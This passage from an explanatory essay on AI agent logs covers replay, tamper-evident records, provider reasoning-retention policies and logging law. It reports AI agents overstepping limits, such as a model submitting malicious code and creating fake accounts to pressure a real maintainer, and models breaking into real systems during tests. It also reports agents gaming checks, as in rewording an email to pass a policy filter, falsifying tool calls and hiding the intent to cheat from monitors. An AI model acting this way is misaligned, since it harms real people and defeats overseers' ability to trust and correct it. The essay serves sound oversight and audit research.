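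Token numbers also preserve details that plain text can lose. A model's input includes control markers, such as one that opens the user's turn, and an attacker can type the same characters on a web page. The real marker and the imitation may be identical in a text log but have different token numbers. Software can also split the same word into tokens in more than one way, so an auditor who converts saved text back into tokens may not get the sequence the model received.

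A complete log also includes discarded attempts. A harness may discard a response because the tool call was malformed, the connection dropped or a policy check blocked it. Nian and colleagues point out that in the email case, an auditor who doesn't know about the blocked draft can't tell a clean run from one in which the agent reworded its email to get past the check. A selective log can include blocked drafts, but only if its designers thought to record them. Even a log meant to be complete will omit discarded responses if the harness writes it from the final transcript instead of recording tokens as the model produces them.

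Finally, the complete log gives an auditor a starting point for replay. To rerun the email agent from just before it sent the email, the auditor needs everything that was in the model's context at that point.

### Cheap to store, expensive to read

A long run of 5 million tokens, at about 4 bytes each, would take up about 20 MB, roughly the size of a handful of phone photos. Saving every request in full would take more space because each request repeats most of the one before. If the run made 1,000 requests averaging 100,000 tokens, they would take up about 400 MB, though software can avoid this by storing only what changed.

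Activations take up far more space than text. If the model has 60 layers and each layer outputs 8,192 numbers per token at 2 bytes per number, one token needs 60 × 8,192 × 2 = 983,040 bytes, or about 1 MB. The whole run would need about 5 TB, which is 250,000 times as much as the text. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing the text would cost a small fraction of a cent each month and storing the activations about $100. A log of every token therefore leaves out most of the computation, and even the 5 TB would include only each layer's output, not the intermediate numbers used to produce it.

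The main expense is reading the logs. Five million tokens is about 3.75 million English words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. AI readers are faster, but in the Hugging Face investigation they cost around $300 per transcript.

A company can still keep everything and read very little of it. After disclosing three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. In January, nobody knew that these incidents would be worth searching for, so a log designed around the risks known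 then might not have contained the evidence.

### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

A model doesn't choose its next token directly. It gives every possible token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one at random. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the email agent's next token is "send" with probability 0.70 and "ask" with probability 0.30. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "send" if the number is below 0.70. A draw of 0.64 sends the email, while a draw of 0.85 makes the agent ask first. Someone who saves the seed, the starting value for the software's random numbers, can repeat the draws later. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, because the software always picks the token with the highest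 score.

Even so, the output can change, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition affects the rounding. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

The order of addition changes because servers process many customers' requests together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each request requires adding four numbers. With one request, the chip splits the work between two processors and computes (a+b)+(c+d). With four requests, it has enough work to give each processor whole requests, and it adds each request's numbers in sequence, as ((a+b)+c)+d. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies variation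 in batch size (the number of requests processed together) as the largest source of inconsistent results. A company could therefore save its agent's input perfectly and still get a different answer on a rerun, because the server was processing a different number of requests.

The differences are tiny and rarely change a token. In the email example, a shift in the boundary from 0.7000 to 0.6999 changes the token only if the random draw falls between those two values. But each token becomes part of the next input, so one changed token can alter everything after it. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a 10,000-token response would be identical only about 37% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Zhao and colleagues cite research on hosted models in which supposedly deterministic runs produced gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst scores on a task.

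### What exact replay requires

| What to save | Why replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Input tokens, including system messages and summaries | A changed instruction can change every later token |
| The exact model version | Providers update models and retire old ones |
| Sampling settings and seed | They determine which token the software draws |
| Software versions, number format, type of chip and how the model was divided among chips | They affect how the numbers are rounded |
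| Tool results, in order | Calling a tool again could return new data or send a second email |

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as deterministic if two runs with the same model, setup, prompt and starting sampler state produce scores that are identical to the last bit at every position both runs reach. The scores don't have to be right, so a server that makes the same mistake each time would still count as deterministic.

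They tested vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, in the modes meant to achieve this. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. On a smaller Gemma model, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. Vosti, which the team built and checked with machine-verified proofs, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The proofs assume that some components work correctly, such as the software that translates the code for the chip.

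Lost speed is the main obstacle to using any of this in ordinary service. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical runs from a small model in September 2025 but lost about 61.5% of throughput, and that SGLang's developers later cut the loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request that needed exact repeatability could slow every other request in its batch, reducing throughput by 56%.

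Zhao and colleagues reduced the slowdown by keeping the amount of work per step constant, filling empty places with dummy requests. One step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the usual deterministic method and 32.6 with theirs. The remaining slowdown might be acceptable for an agent that moves large sums of money, but the company has to choose the method before the run. After an incident on an ordinary server, exact replay would also require a record of which other requests shared each batch, and few companies would have a reason to keep one.

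### Checking that the stated model wrote the log

Replay can also help an auditor who suspects that a log is fake, or that a provider used a cheaper model than the one it named. The auditor runs the stated model on the logged input and output to score every token, then uses the saved seed to check whether the software would have drawn each logged token. Each check starts from the logged text up to that point, so one mismatch doesn't affect later checks.

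An auditor can't require scores to match bit for bit unless the original server was deterministic, because honest logs would fail the check. Qin and colleagues ran a similar comparison by generating a response and then running it through a separate copy of the model. With vLLM in its ordinary mode, the two copies' scores for Llama were identical at only 53 of 384 positions.

An auditor can instead count mismatched tokens, which allows for some mismatches in a genuine log. Suppose a genuine log has one mismatch per 1,000 tokens, and text from a different model has one per 20. Over 10,000 tokens, the auditor would expect about 10 mismatches from the genuine log and 500 from the other, a difference that is easy to detect. But if someone replaced a single 20-token sentence with text from the other model, the change would add about one mismatch, and the auditor probably wouldn't notice.

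The check's more basic weakness is that it shows only that the model could have produced this text from this input, not that it did so in the disputed run. A company could rerun its agent with harmless instructions and hand over that log instead. That log would pass the check, so the auditor would have to compare it with something outside the company's control, such as the email the customer received. The auditor also needs access to the model. If the model is proprietary, the auditor usually has to trust the provider to check its own log or find a third party that the provider will give access to.

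### Changing one condition

Exact replay does little to explain why an agent did something, because it just reproduces the same behaviour. To find the cause, an investigator has to change something and see whether the behaviour changes too. UK AISI did this with its July incident, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it.

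The institute had first examined the logs using automated scanning and expert reading. This established what Mythos 5 had done, but Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that researchers were still unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". The obvious explanation was that it had mistaken them for characters in the test and would have stopped if it had known they were real. The log couldn't confirm this, because nobody had told Mythos 5 during the run that they were real.

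In a study published in October 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues cut the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and summarised everything up to that point. They removed the misleading words from the summary and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the accounts were older than the exercise and that an attack would affect real people. They then let Mythos 5 continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access made up tool results based on the original transcripts. They ran the experiment 25 times for each number of clarifications tested.

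Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. But when the researchers asked it directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told Mythos 5 to undo what it had already done, and the attack continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The summary had already stated that the people were real and out of scope, so a direct order seems to have made much more difference than the facts.

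The replay suggests that labelling real targets more clearly, which a company that had read only the log might have tried, wouldn't have been enough on its own to prevent a repeat. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it get on with the task. In another experiment, they questioned it after every turn and found that it called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on. In 18 of that experiment's 25 runs, an AI reviewer judged that the tool results pointed against any link between the maintainer and the test. It judged that they pointed towards a link in only one run.

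Anthropic had a similar experience with its own incidents. In July, it said Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, after rerunning edited transcripts and using other methods, it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was what Claude had said. In one experiment, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when the reminder came at the end of the input, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after it.

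Reruns can also show whether a recorded outcome was typical. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. In most of Anthropic's reruns the model kept attacking, so stopping may have been luck rather than the good judgement that someone reading the log would reasonably infer. Random sampling helps here, because a deterministic replay would have shown the model stopping every time.

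These studies didn't reproduce the original runs exactly. Järviniemi and colleagues used a summary instead of the full conversation, and the edited summary still listed the malicious code among the next steps, which may have made Mythos 5 more likely to continue. They also chose random sets of clarifications, so the results don't show each one's effect. The simulated tools are also a growing weakness. In a related set of simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and the researchers left it out of their main replay analysis because they couldn't tell how it would have acted otherwise.

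So an auditor doesn't strictly need every token to test a cause. But the researchers needed a detailed transcript to write an accurate summary and make the simulated results realistic. They also relied on the agents' raw reasoning, which they considered crucial to understanding the incident.

### Making changes detectable

All this assumes that nobody has altered the log. At the lowest of Nian and colleagues' four levels of protection, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. Users can add entries to an append-only log but can't delete or reorder old ones, though an auditor has to trust whoever runs the storage. Zhang and colleagues kept their agents' records in such a log.

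The next level is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing even one letter gives a completely different fingerprint. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it, so that if eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is the hash function, its fingerprint is

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

For the email agent, a chain might look like this, with fingerprints shortened to three characters.

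| Entry | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02, agent reads customer record | none | 7c1 |
| 14:05, employee approves second draft | 7c1 | e40 |
| 14:06, mail server delivers email | e40 | 92b |

If someone later changes "second draft" to "first draft", the approval's fingerprint changes to, say, 5d8. The next entry still contains e40, and the mismatch shows an auditor where to look. Finding different text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

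But someone who controls the whole log can change the approval and then recalculate every fingerprint after it. They can also delete the most recent entries and still leave a valid chain. The company can guard against this by giving the latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. If a customer already has 92b, the company can't replace the chain that led to it without being caught. If the company sends a fingerprint every hour, a dishonest employee would have at most an hour to rewrite an entry undetected.

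At the highest level, the recorder signs entries with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures without trusting the system that stored them. A signature identifies the key that signed an entry, so its reliability depends on how well that key is protected. A company that holds its own signing key could rewrite the log and sign it again, so it is still worth keeping copies of the fingerprints outside the company. None of these techniques is new, but Nian and colleagues found that only two of the existing approaches they surveyed used tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

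### True, false and missing entries

A hash chain or signature can show that nobody has changed an entry since it was written, but not that the entry was true. If a logger had immediately signed the Hugging Face transcripts that contained falsified tool calls, it would have preserved the false entries. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can try to leave a clean-looking trace even if it can't alter the trace afterwards.

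Log entries can also mislead when nobody is being dishonest. In UK AISI's replays, between 15% and 45% of transcripts with summarised reasoning contained a refusal to continue, depending on the model. A refusal also appeared in the original incident. Järviniemi and colleagues think these refusals came from the separate model that wrote the summaries. Even if the summaries were perfectly protected, an auditor reading them might conclude that the agent had refused to continue when it was attacking someone.

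The best protection against false entries is for each outside system, such as the mail server or the approval system, to sign the entries it writes. To fake the email's history, an agent would then have to compromise several systems instead of one. The log can also include the agent's own claims if they are labeled as such.

Missing entries are harder to detect. If the recorder numbers its entries, an auditor can see that entry 48 is missing. But if the approval system never sent anything to the log, the numbering has no gap. Whole runs can be missed in the same way. In October 2026, METR reported that some of OpenAI's training runs had been outside its monitoring when METR's review began.

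To find missing runs, an auditor needs a second list of runs that someone made for another purpose. Billing records are a good candidate because a run that used ten hours of computing time but left no transcript would be easy to spot.

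## Privacy, trade secrets and the law on keeping agent logs

Billing records can also show how much of an agent's reasoning is hidden from its owner. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, gives an example response of 1,186 tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. The customer pays for all 1,186 but receives the text of only the 162 that aren't reasoning. If a law required every company to log its agents' raw reasoning, many would therefore have to log text that their provider doesn't give them.

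### What a business customer receives

OpenAI doesn't release the raw reasoning of the models it hosts. A customer can request a summary and an encrypted block of the reasoning, which Codex uses to carry reasoning from one step to the next. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement. By default the customer can read only the final answer, with a summary available as an option. An encrypted "signature" accompanies every stretch of reasoning.

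Anthropic's *Thinking* is the most explicit of the three, stating that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Newer Claude models omit even the summary unless the customer turns it on. Only customers who run downloadable models routinely get the raw text. OpenAI has released one such model, gpt-oss. Its guide, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, explains how to pass the model's reasoning along and notes that OpenAI's hosted models won't offer this for now.

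| Model | Raw reasoning | Readable summary | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted models | No | On request | On request |
| Newer Claude models | No | On request | With all reasoning |
| Gemini 3 models | No | On request | With all reasoning |
| Downloadable models such as gpt-oss | Yes, for whoever runs the model | Not needed | Not needed |

A company can store the encrypted copy of Claude's reasoning for years without learning what it contains. Anthropic's servers use the copy to verify that Claude wrote the reasoning, which is something auditors want. But a copy from Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's leading models, works only with that model and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic retired both, the company might have a copy that no available model could use.

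The same design makes it harder to test what caused an agent's behavior. UK AISI learned a good deal about Mythos 5 by editing the record of a run and letting the model continue. If a customer edits an earlier message in a conversation with one of the newest Claude models, the server may reject the reasoning blocks that came after it. The customer can start again from a summary, as UK AISI did, but can't easily change one fact and keep the rest of the agent's reasoning in place. The customer also can't change the temperature on those models to remove the randomness from their output.

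Auditors object to summaries mainly because a different model writes them. Anthropic confirms this, and says that the reasoning model never receives the summary. An auditor who reads "Preparing a reply to the customer" is therefore reading a second model's account of the first model's text, and that text may itself misrepresent the computation. The false refusals in UK AISI's replays show that summarizing can introduce further errors.

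Customers can't rely on asking the agent to repeat its reasoning in its reply. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse such a request and label it "reasoning extraction". Some Claude models write short progress notes between tool calls for the person watching, but the customer receives only a summary of each note.

### Why providers hold it back

OpenAI began hiding its models' reasoning from users with its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes the company's reasons, which included user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the chain of thought. OpenAI also didn't want users to see reasoning that it hadn't trained to follow its content rules. Willison, who builds software on these models, was unhappy with the decision. He took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from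 training on the text.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese rivals, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Just Security notes that OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts to copy their models.

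This is a good reason not to give raw reasoning to every account holder, since an attacker can open thousands of accounts. It is a much weaker reason to withhold it from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. An auditor investigating one leaked email might need a few dozen exchanges, whereas even DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three, involved more than 150,000.

If paying customers could read the model's reasoning, OpenAI would have a commercial reason to sanitise the text that its own monitors read. This makes the wish to monitor a better argument for withholding the reasoning than it first appears. But that argument, too, is about wide release, and it doesn't explain why an investigator with a specific complaint should have to rely on a summary.

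### How long anyone keeps it

The retention period depends on the product a company uses. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It keeps conversations stored in its service for saved conversations until the customer deletes them.

According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company doesn't keep conversations by default for most models. An older help page, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, promises only to delete them within 30 days, so a careful customer would check the contract. Anthropic does keep transcripts of the agents it hosts until the customer deletes them. For organisations that use its compliance service, it also keeps transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' own machines for six years by default. The same model doing the same work could therefore leave no transcript with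 Anthropic or one that lasts for years, depending on which service the customer uses.

Zero data retention, which banks, hospitals and law firms often want, has exceptions. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. An auditor might therefore find that a provider has kept a classifier's result but not the text it flagged.

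On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering these terms to most customers for its most capable models and began keeping those models' prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access.

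Anthropic expected customers to dislike this. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which the company wrote that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success", particularly if competitors didn't do the same. In August, OpenAI announced its alternative, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys. Automated checks look for patterns across requests and send OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem.

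Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* then announced a scheme that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage and sends alerts to their own staff. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some eligible customers can have zero retention in the meantime.

Both schemes are better for auditors than a promise to store nothing, because a log exists somewhere for a while. But the customer whose agent misbehaved now holds the main copy, and could delete it without being detected unless an outsider holds the log's fingerprints. Both companies also designed these schemes mainly to catch people misusing a model. An auditor investigating an honest company's careless agent has slightly different needs, and 30 days may be too short. Anthropic, for example, took more than six months to find its own incident from January 2026.

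### What reasoning reveals about people

An agent's reasoning can contain more personal information than its actions do. Suppose the customer in the email case has asked the company not to deliver on Tuesdays and Fridays because of hospital visits. The agent might write in its reasoning, "She probably has kidney disease, so I'll be sympathetic about the delay," and then send a kind message that doesn't mention her health. The reasoning log would still contain a medical guess about a named woman, and the guess may be wrong.

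Under European data protection law, that sentence would almost certainly be her personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam answers were the candidate's personal data, because personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the court held that the stricter rules for sensitive data, such as data about health or sexual orientation, also apply to information that reveals it indirectly. The customer could therefore ask the company for a copy of what its agent had written about her, subject to other people's rights.

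The data minimisation rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose. Its storage limitation rule forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. Neither rule bans logs, and companies must also keep personal data secure and be able to show that they follow the regulation, which are both hard to do without records.

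The company has to start with a purpose for keeping logs, such as finding out whether its agent disclosed an address. That requires the email and perhaps the database query, but not the agent's reasoning about a person's health. The case for keeping the reasoning is much stronger if the company wants to find out why the agent disclosed the address, or to catch misconduct that the actions don't reveal. Keeping logs just in case they become useful doesn't count as a purpose, so it is difficult to justify keeping every token of every run indefinitely.

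When a company relies on its own legitimate interests, the Court of Justice asks whether it could achieve its aim as effectively by less intrusive means. In the command-line study by Shiromani and Richter, a monitor needed the reasoning to catch 23% of the cheating. A company whose agents do comparable work could cite that figure as a reason to log reasoning, but one whose agents only look up opening hours would have trouble explaining why it needs the same log.

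European law also addresses trade secrets. In a 2025 case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a woman had been refused a phone contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. If the company believed the details were trade secrets, it had to give them to the regulator or a court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. An AI provider could likewise give an agent's raw reasoning to a regulator or court.

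But the ruling concerns explanations, and the hint experiments showed that a reasoning log can leave out the real cause. A company that offered such a log as its explanation might unknowingly give the customer a false account.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A court can order a company to keep conversations that it has promised to delete, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement, and argued that users' conversations might contain copies of their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

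The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and business customers on standard terms. It didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had never stored their text.

OpenAI's general duty to save new conversations lasted about four and a half months. In October 2025, Judge Wang approved an agreement that ended it from 26 September onwards, though OpenAI had to keep the conversations it had already set aside. In November she ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

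None of those users was a party to the case or under investigation, which makes this different from keeping one agent's log after a complaint. A court can extend a 30-day retention period and order a company to hand over what it has kept, but it can't recover text that nobody stored. A lawyer who cared only about litigation would therefore probably recommend zero retention to companies deciding what to log.

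### Ways to keep less and still investigate

Redaction is the most obvious compromise. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) reports on a downloadable model that finds details such as names and bank account numbers so that users can remove them. A company could run an agent's reasoning through the model before storing it.

In a privacy investigation, however, the redacted details may be the evidence. If the log reads "I'll include [address]", the auditor can't tell whether the agent used the customer's address or her neighbour's. The company could instead replace each detail with a consistent code and keep the key separately, so the auditor could tell the two addresses apart. Under the GDPR, coded text is still personal data while someone can reverse the coding, but the regulation encourages coding because it reduces the risk to the people described.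 Redaction also does little to stop readers from inferring who someone is. A note that someone in a small village has dialysis on Tuesdays may identify her even with her name removed.

Deleting reasoning logs after a short period, but keeping the relevant ones longer after an incident, seems more promising. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs a day, and the company deletes the reasoning after 30 days unless somebody complains or a monitor raises an alarm. The company then stores reasoning from about 30,000 runs at any time. If there are 20 incidents a year and investigators freeze 50 runs for each, the company keeps the reasoning from 1,000 of the year's 365,000 runs for longer, or about 0.3%. It could keep the boundary record for a year or more, since that usually contains less speculation about people.

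This scheme's weakness is that some harms take longer than 30 days to discover. A customer may not learn until spring that an agent mishandled her claim in autumn. By then the logged reasoning has been deleted, and investigators have to rely on the boundary record and new tests. A longer retention period would be easier to justify for an agent that decides insurance claims.

A third option is to let auditors read the material where it is, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, with limits on what they may quote. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* describes a similar proposal from researchers at the University of Oxford and the safety organisation SaferAI. Developers would publish redacted or aggregate figures and give the full operational data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. This protects trade secrets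 well, but the public has to rely on the auditor's judgement. Few auditors can also spend weeks at a provider's offices to investigate a single customer's email.

The encrypted blocks could make that easier. Customers already hold encrypted copies of their agents' reasoning, which the provider's servers can decrypt. A provider could agree to decrypt particular blocks for an approved auditor after an incident. The customer would never need to hold readable text, the provider wouldn't need to store the text at all, and the encryption would help show that nobody had changed it. But the provider would have to keep old keys working for as long as investigations might need them. None of the three companies' developer guides describes such a service.

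### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed logging rules, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or controls safety equipment. An agent that answers customers' emails would usually not be classed as high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and supervise its operation. The article doesn't mention reasoning or tokens. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. An agent's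 boundary record could hold similar entries.

Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and the organisations that use their systems must keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under their control. A company that receives summaries from its provider would therefore have a good argument that Article 26 doesn't require it to obtain the raw text. An authority could argue that reasoning counts as an "event" when nothing else reveals a risk, but that would stretch the wording.

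Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and the member states' governments backed those dates in spring 2026. Where the later dates apply, a company running a hiring agent in 2026 had no duty under the Act to keep the agent's logs.

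Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, which they can show they meet by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Under its chapter on safety and security, they are expected to assess serious risks, document their safeguards and report serious incidents. The code covers reasoning more directly than the Act does, because its examples of possible safeguards include ways to make chain-of-thought reasoning transparent. That example is a suggestion and doesn't require developers, or the companies that rent their models, to log every agent's reasoning.

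California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Help Net Security notes that developers must also assess and report catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. If a developer redacts a document it has to publish, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

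LaRoche points out that state laws don't require developers to keep particular evidence of incidents. This is especially relevant to SB 53's definition of a critical incident, which includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reasoning would often be the best evidence of deception, so a developer that kept no record of it might honestly conclude that it had nothing to report.

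| Rule | Events | Reasoning | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, with logs kept for at least six months | Not mentioned | No |
| EU code of practice, most powerful models | Reports and records of serious incidents | Transparency into it is one suggested safeguard | No |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical incidents | Not mentioned | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Reports of safety incidents | Not mentioned | No |

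Technical standards may eventually define "events" more precisely. The international bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which also concerns the recording of events. Financial firms have older record-keeping duties that apply whatever software they use. In Britain, for example, the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook requires a firm to keep orderly records that are sufficient for the regulator to monitor its compliance. For many agents, a bank could meet that requirement with records of instructions, approvals and transactions. If an agent chose investments for clients, the bank would also need some record of why each one was suitable. The agent's raw chain of thought is one possible record of this, but not obviously the best one.

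Lawmakers have therefore mostly sided so far with those who want records of actions, though probably without weighing the arguments. They drafted Article 12 for AI systems in general, many of which write no reasoning.

### Whether a duty to log reasoning would backfire

If a legislature went further and required every company to keep its agents' raw reasoning, more of the evidence that O'Keefe and Winter think accountability needs would be available. But the quality of that evidence might decline once companies had to keep it.

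The first danger is that companies would favour agents whose reasoning looks clean. Google's accidental penalty produced reasoning like that, and so did a deliberate penalty in experiments OpenAI published in March 2025. OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, and the model kept cheating but learned to hide the intention.

The second danger is that companies switch to models that don't write out their reasoning. If the law covered only reasoning that exists, companies using these models would comply automatically because they would have no reasoning to keep. The models may also be cheaper and faster, and they create less personal data. A law written this way could therefore reward the design that safety researchers most want to discourage.

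Both dangers are real, but neither comes only from a duty to log. The ChatGPT case shows that courts already demand whatever logs exist, so companies have a reason to keep nothing incriminating. The easiest way to do that now is to delete the text or never store it. A duty to keep it would prevent this, but would also increase the temptation to train models to write reasoning that looks harmless. Whether the law did more good than harm would depend on how much harder such training is than deletion. A company that rents its agent from OpenAI or Anthropic can change its retention settings in an afternoon, but it can't retrain the provider's model. It can only switch to another one, and it would need a way to compare the models' reasoning to find the least incriminating.

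Only the providers could shape the reasoning text through training, so the law would have to deal with them separately. It could require them to disclose any training that rewarded or penalised reasoning, and to report how often that reasoning reveals misconduct in staged tests. OpenAI and Google have both voluntarily disclosed that they accidentally penalised reasoning, so the disclosure requirement is at least practical.

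How a log is used matters as much as who keeps it. If each suspicious sentence could lead to a fine, companies would work hard to get rid of suspicious sentences. If penalties instead applied to the agent's actions, and to managers who ignored a warning, a log of candid reasoning would pose much less risk to a careful company and might help its defence. Aviation offers a partial precedent. International rules restrict the use of cockpit voice recordings for purposes other than investigating accidents, partly so that pilots will keep talking freely. With AI agents, the concern is the training company's money rather than a pilot's career, but confidentiality could similarly weaken the company's motive to get rid of suspicious sentences.

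For high-stakes agents, the law could let a company choose between keeping readable reasoning and providing other evidence of comparable value, such as stricter approvals and more frequent tests. A company that chose a model that doesn't produce readable reasoning would then have to do extra work rather than be exempt. Regulators would have to decide what counts as comparable, and nobody has a good measure of that yet.

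A law that made all reasoning public, or punished companies for its contents, would probably leave auditors worse off than no law. It would be easier to defend a narrower law that required companies to keep the reasoning of high-stakes agents for a limited period, and longer after an incident, and allowed only confidential inspection. Even that would work only if providers agreed, or were legally compelled, to provide the reasoning in readable form, which most of their customers don't now receive.
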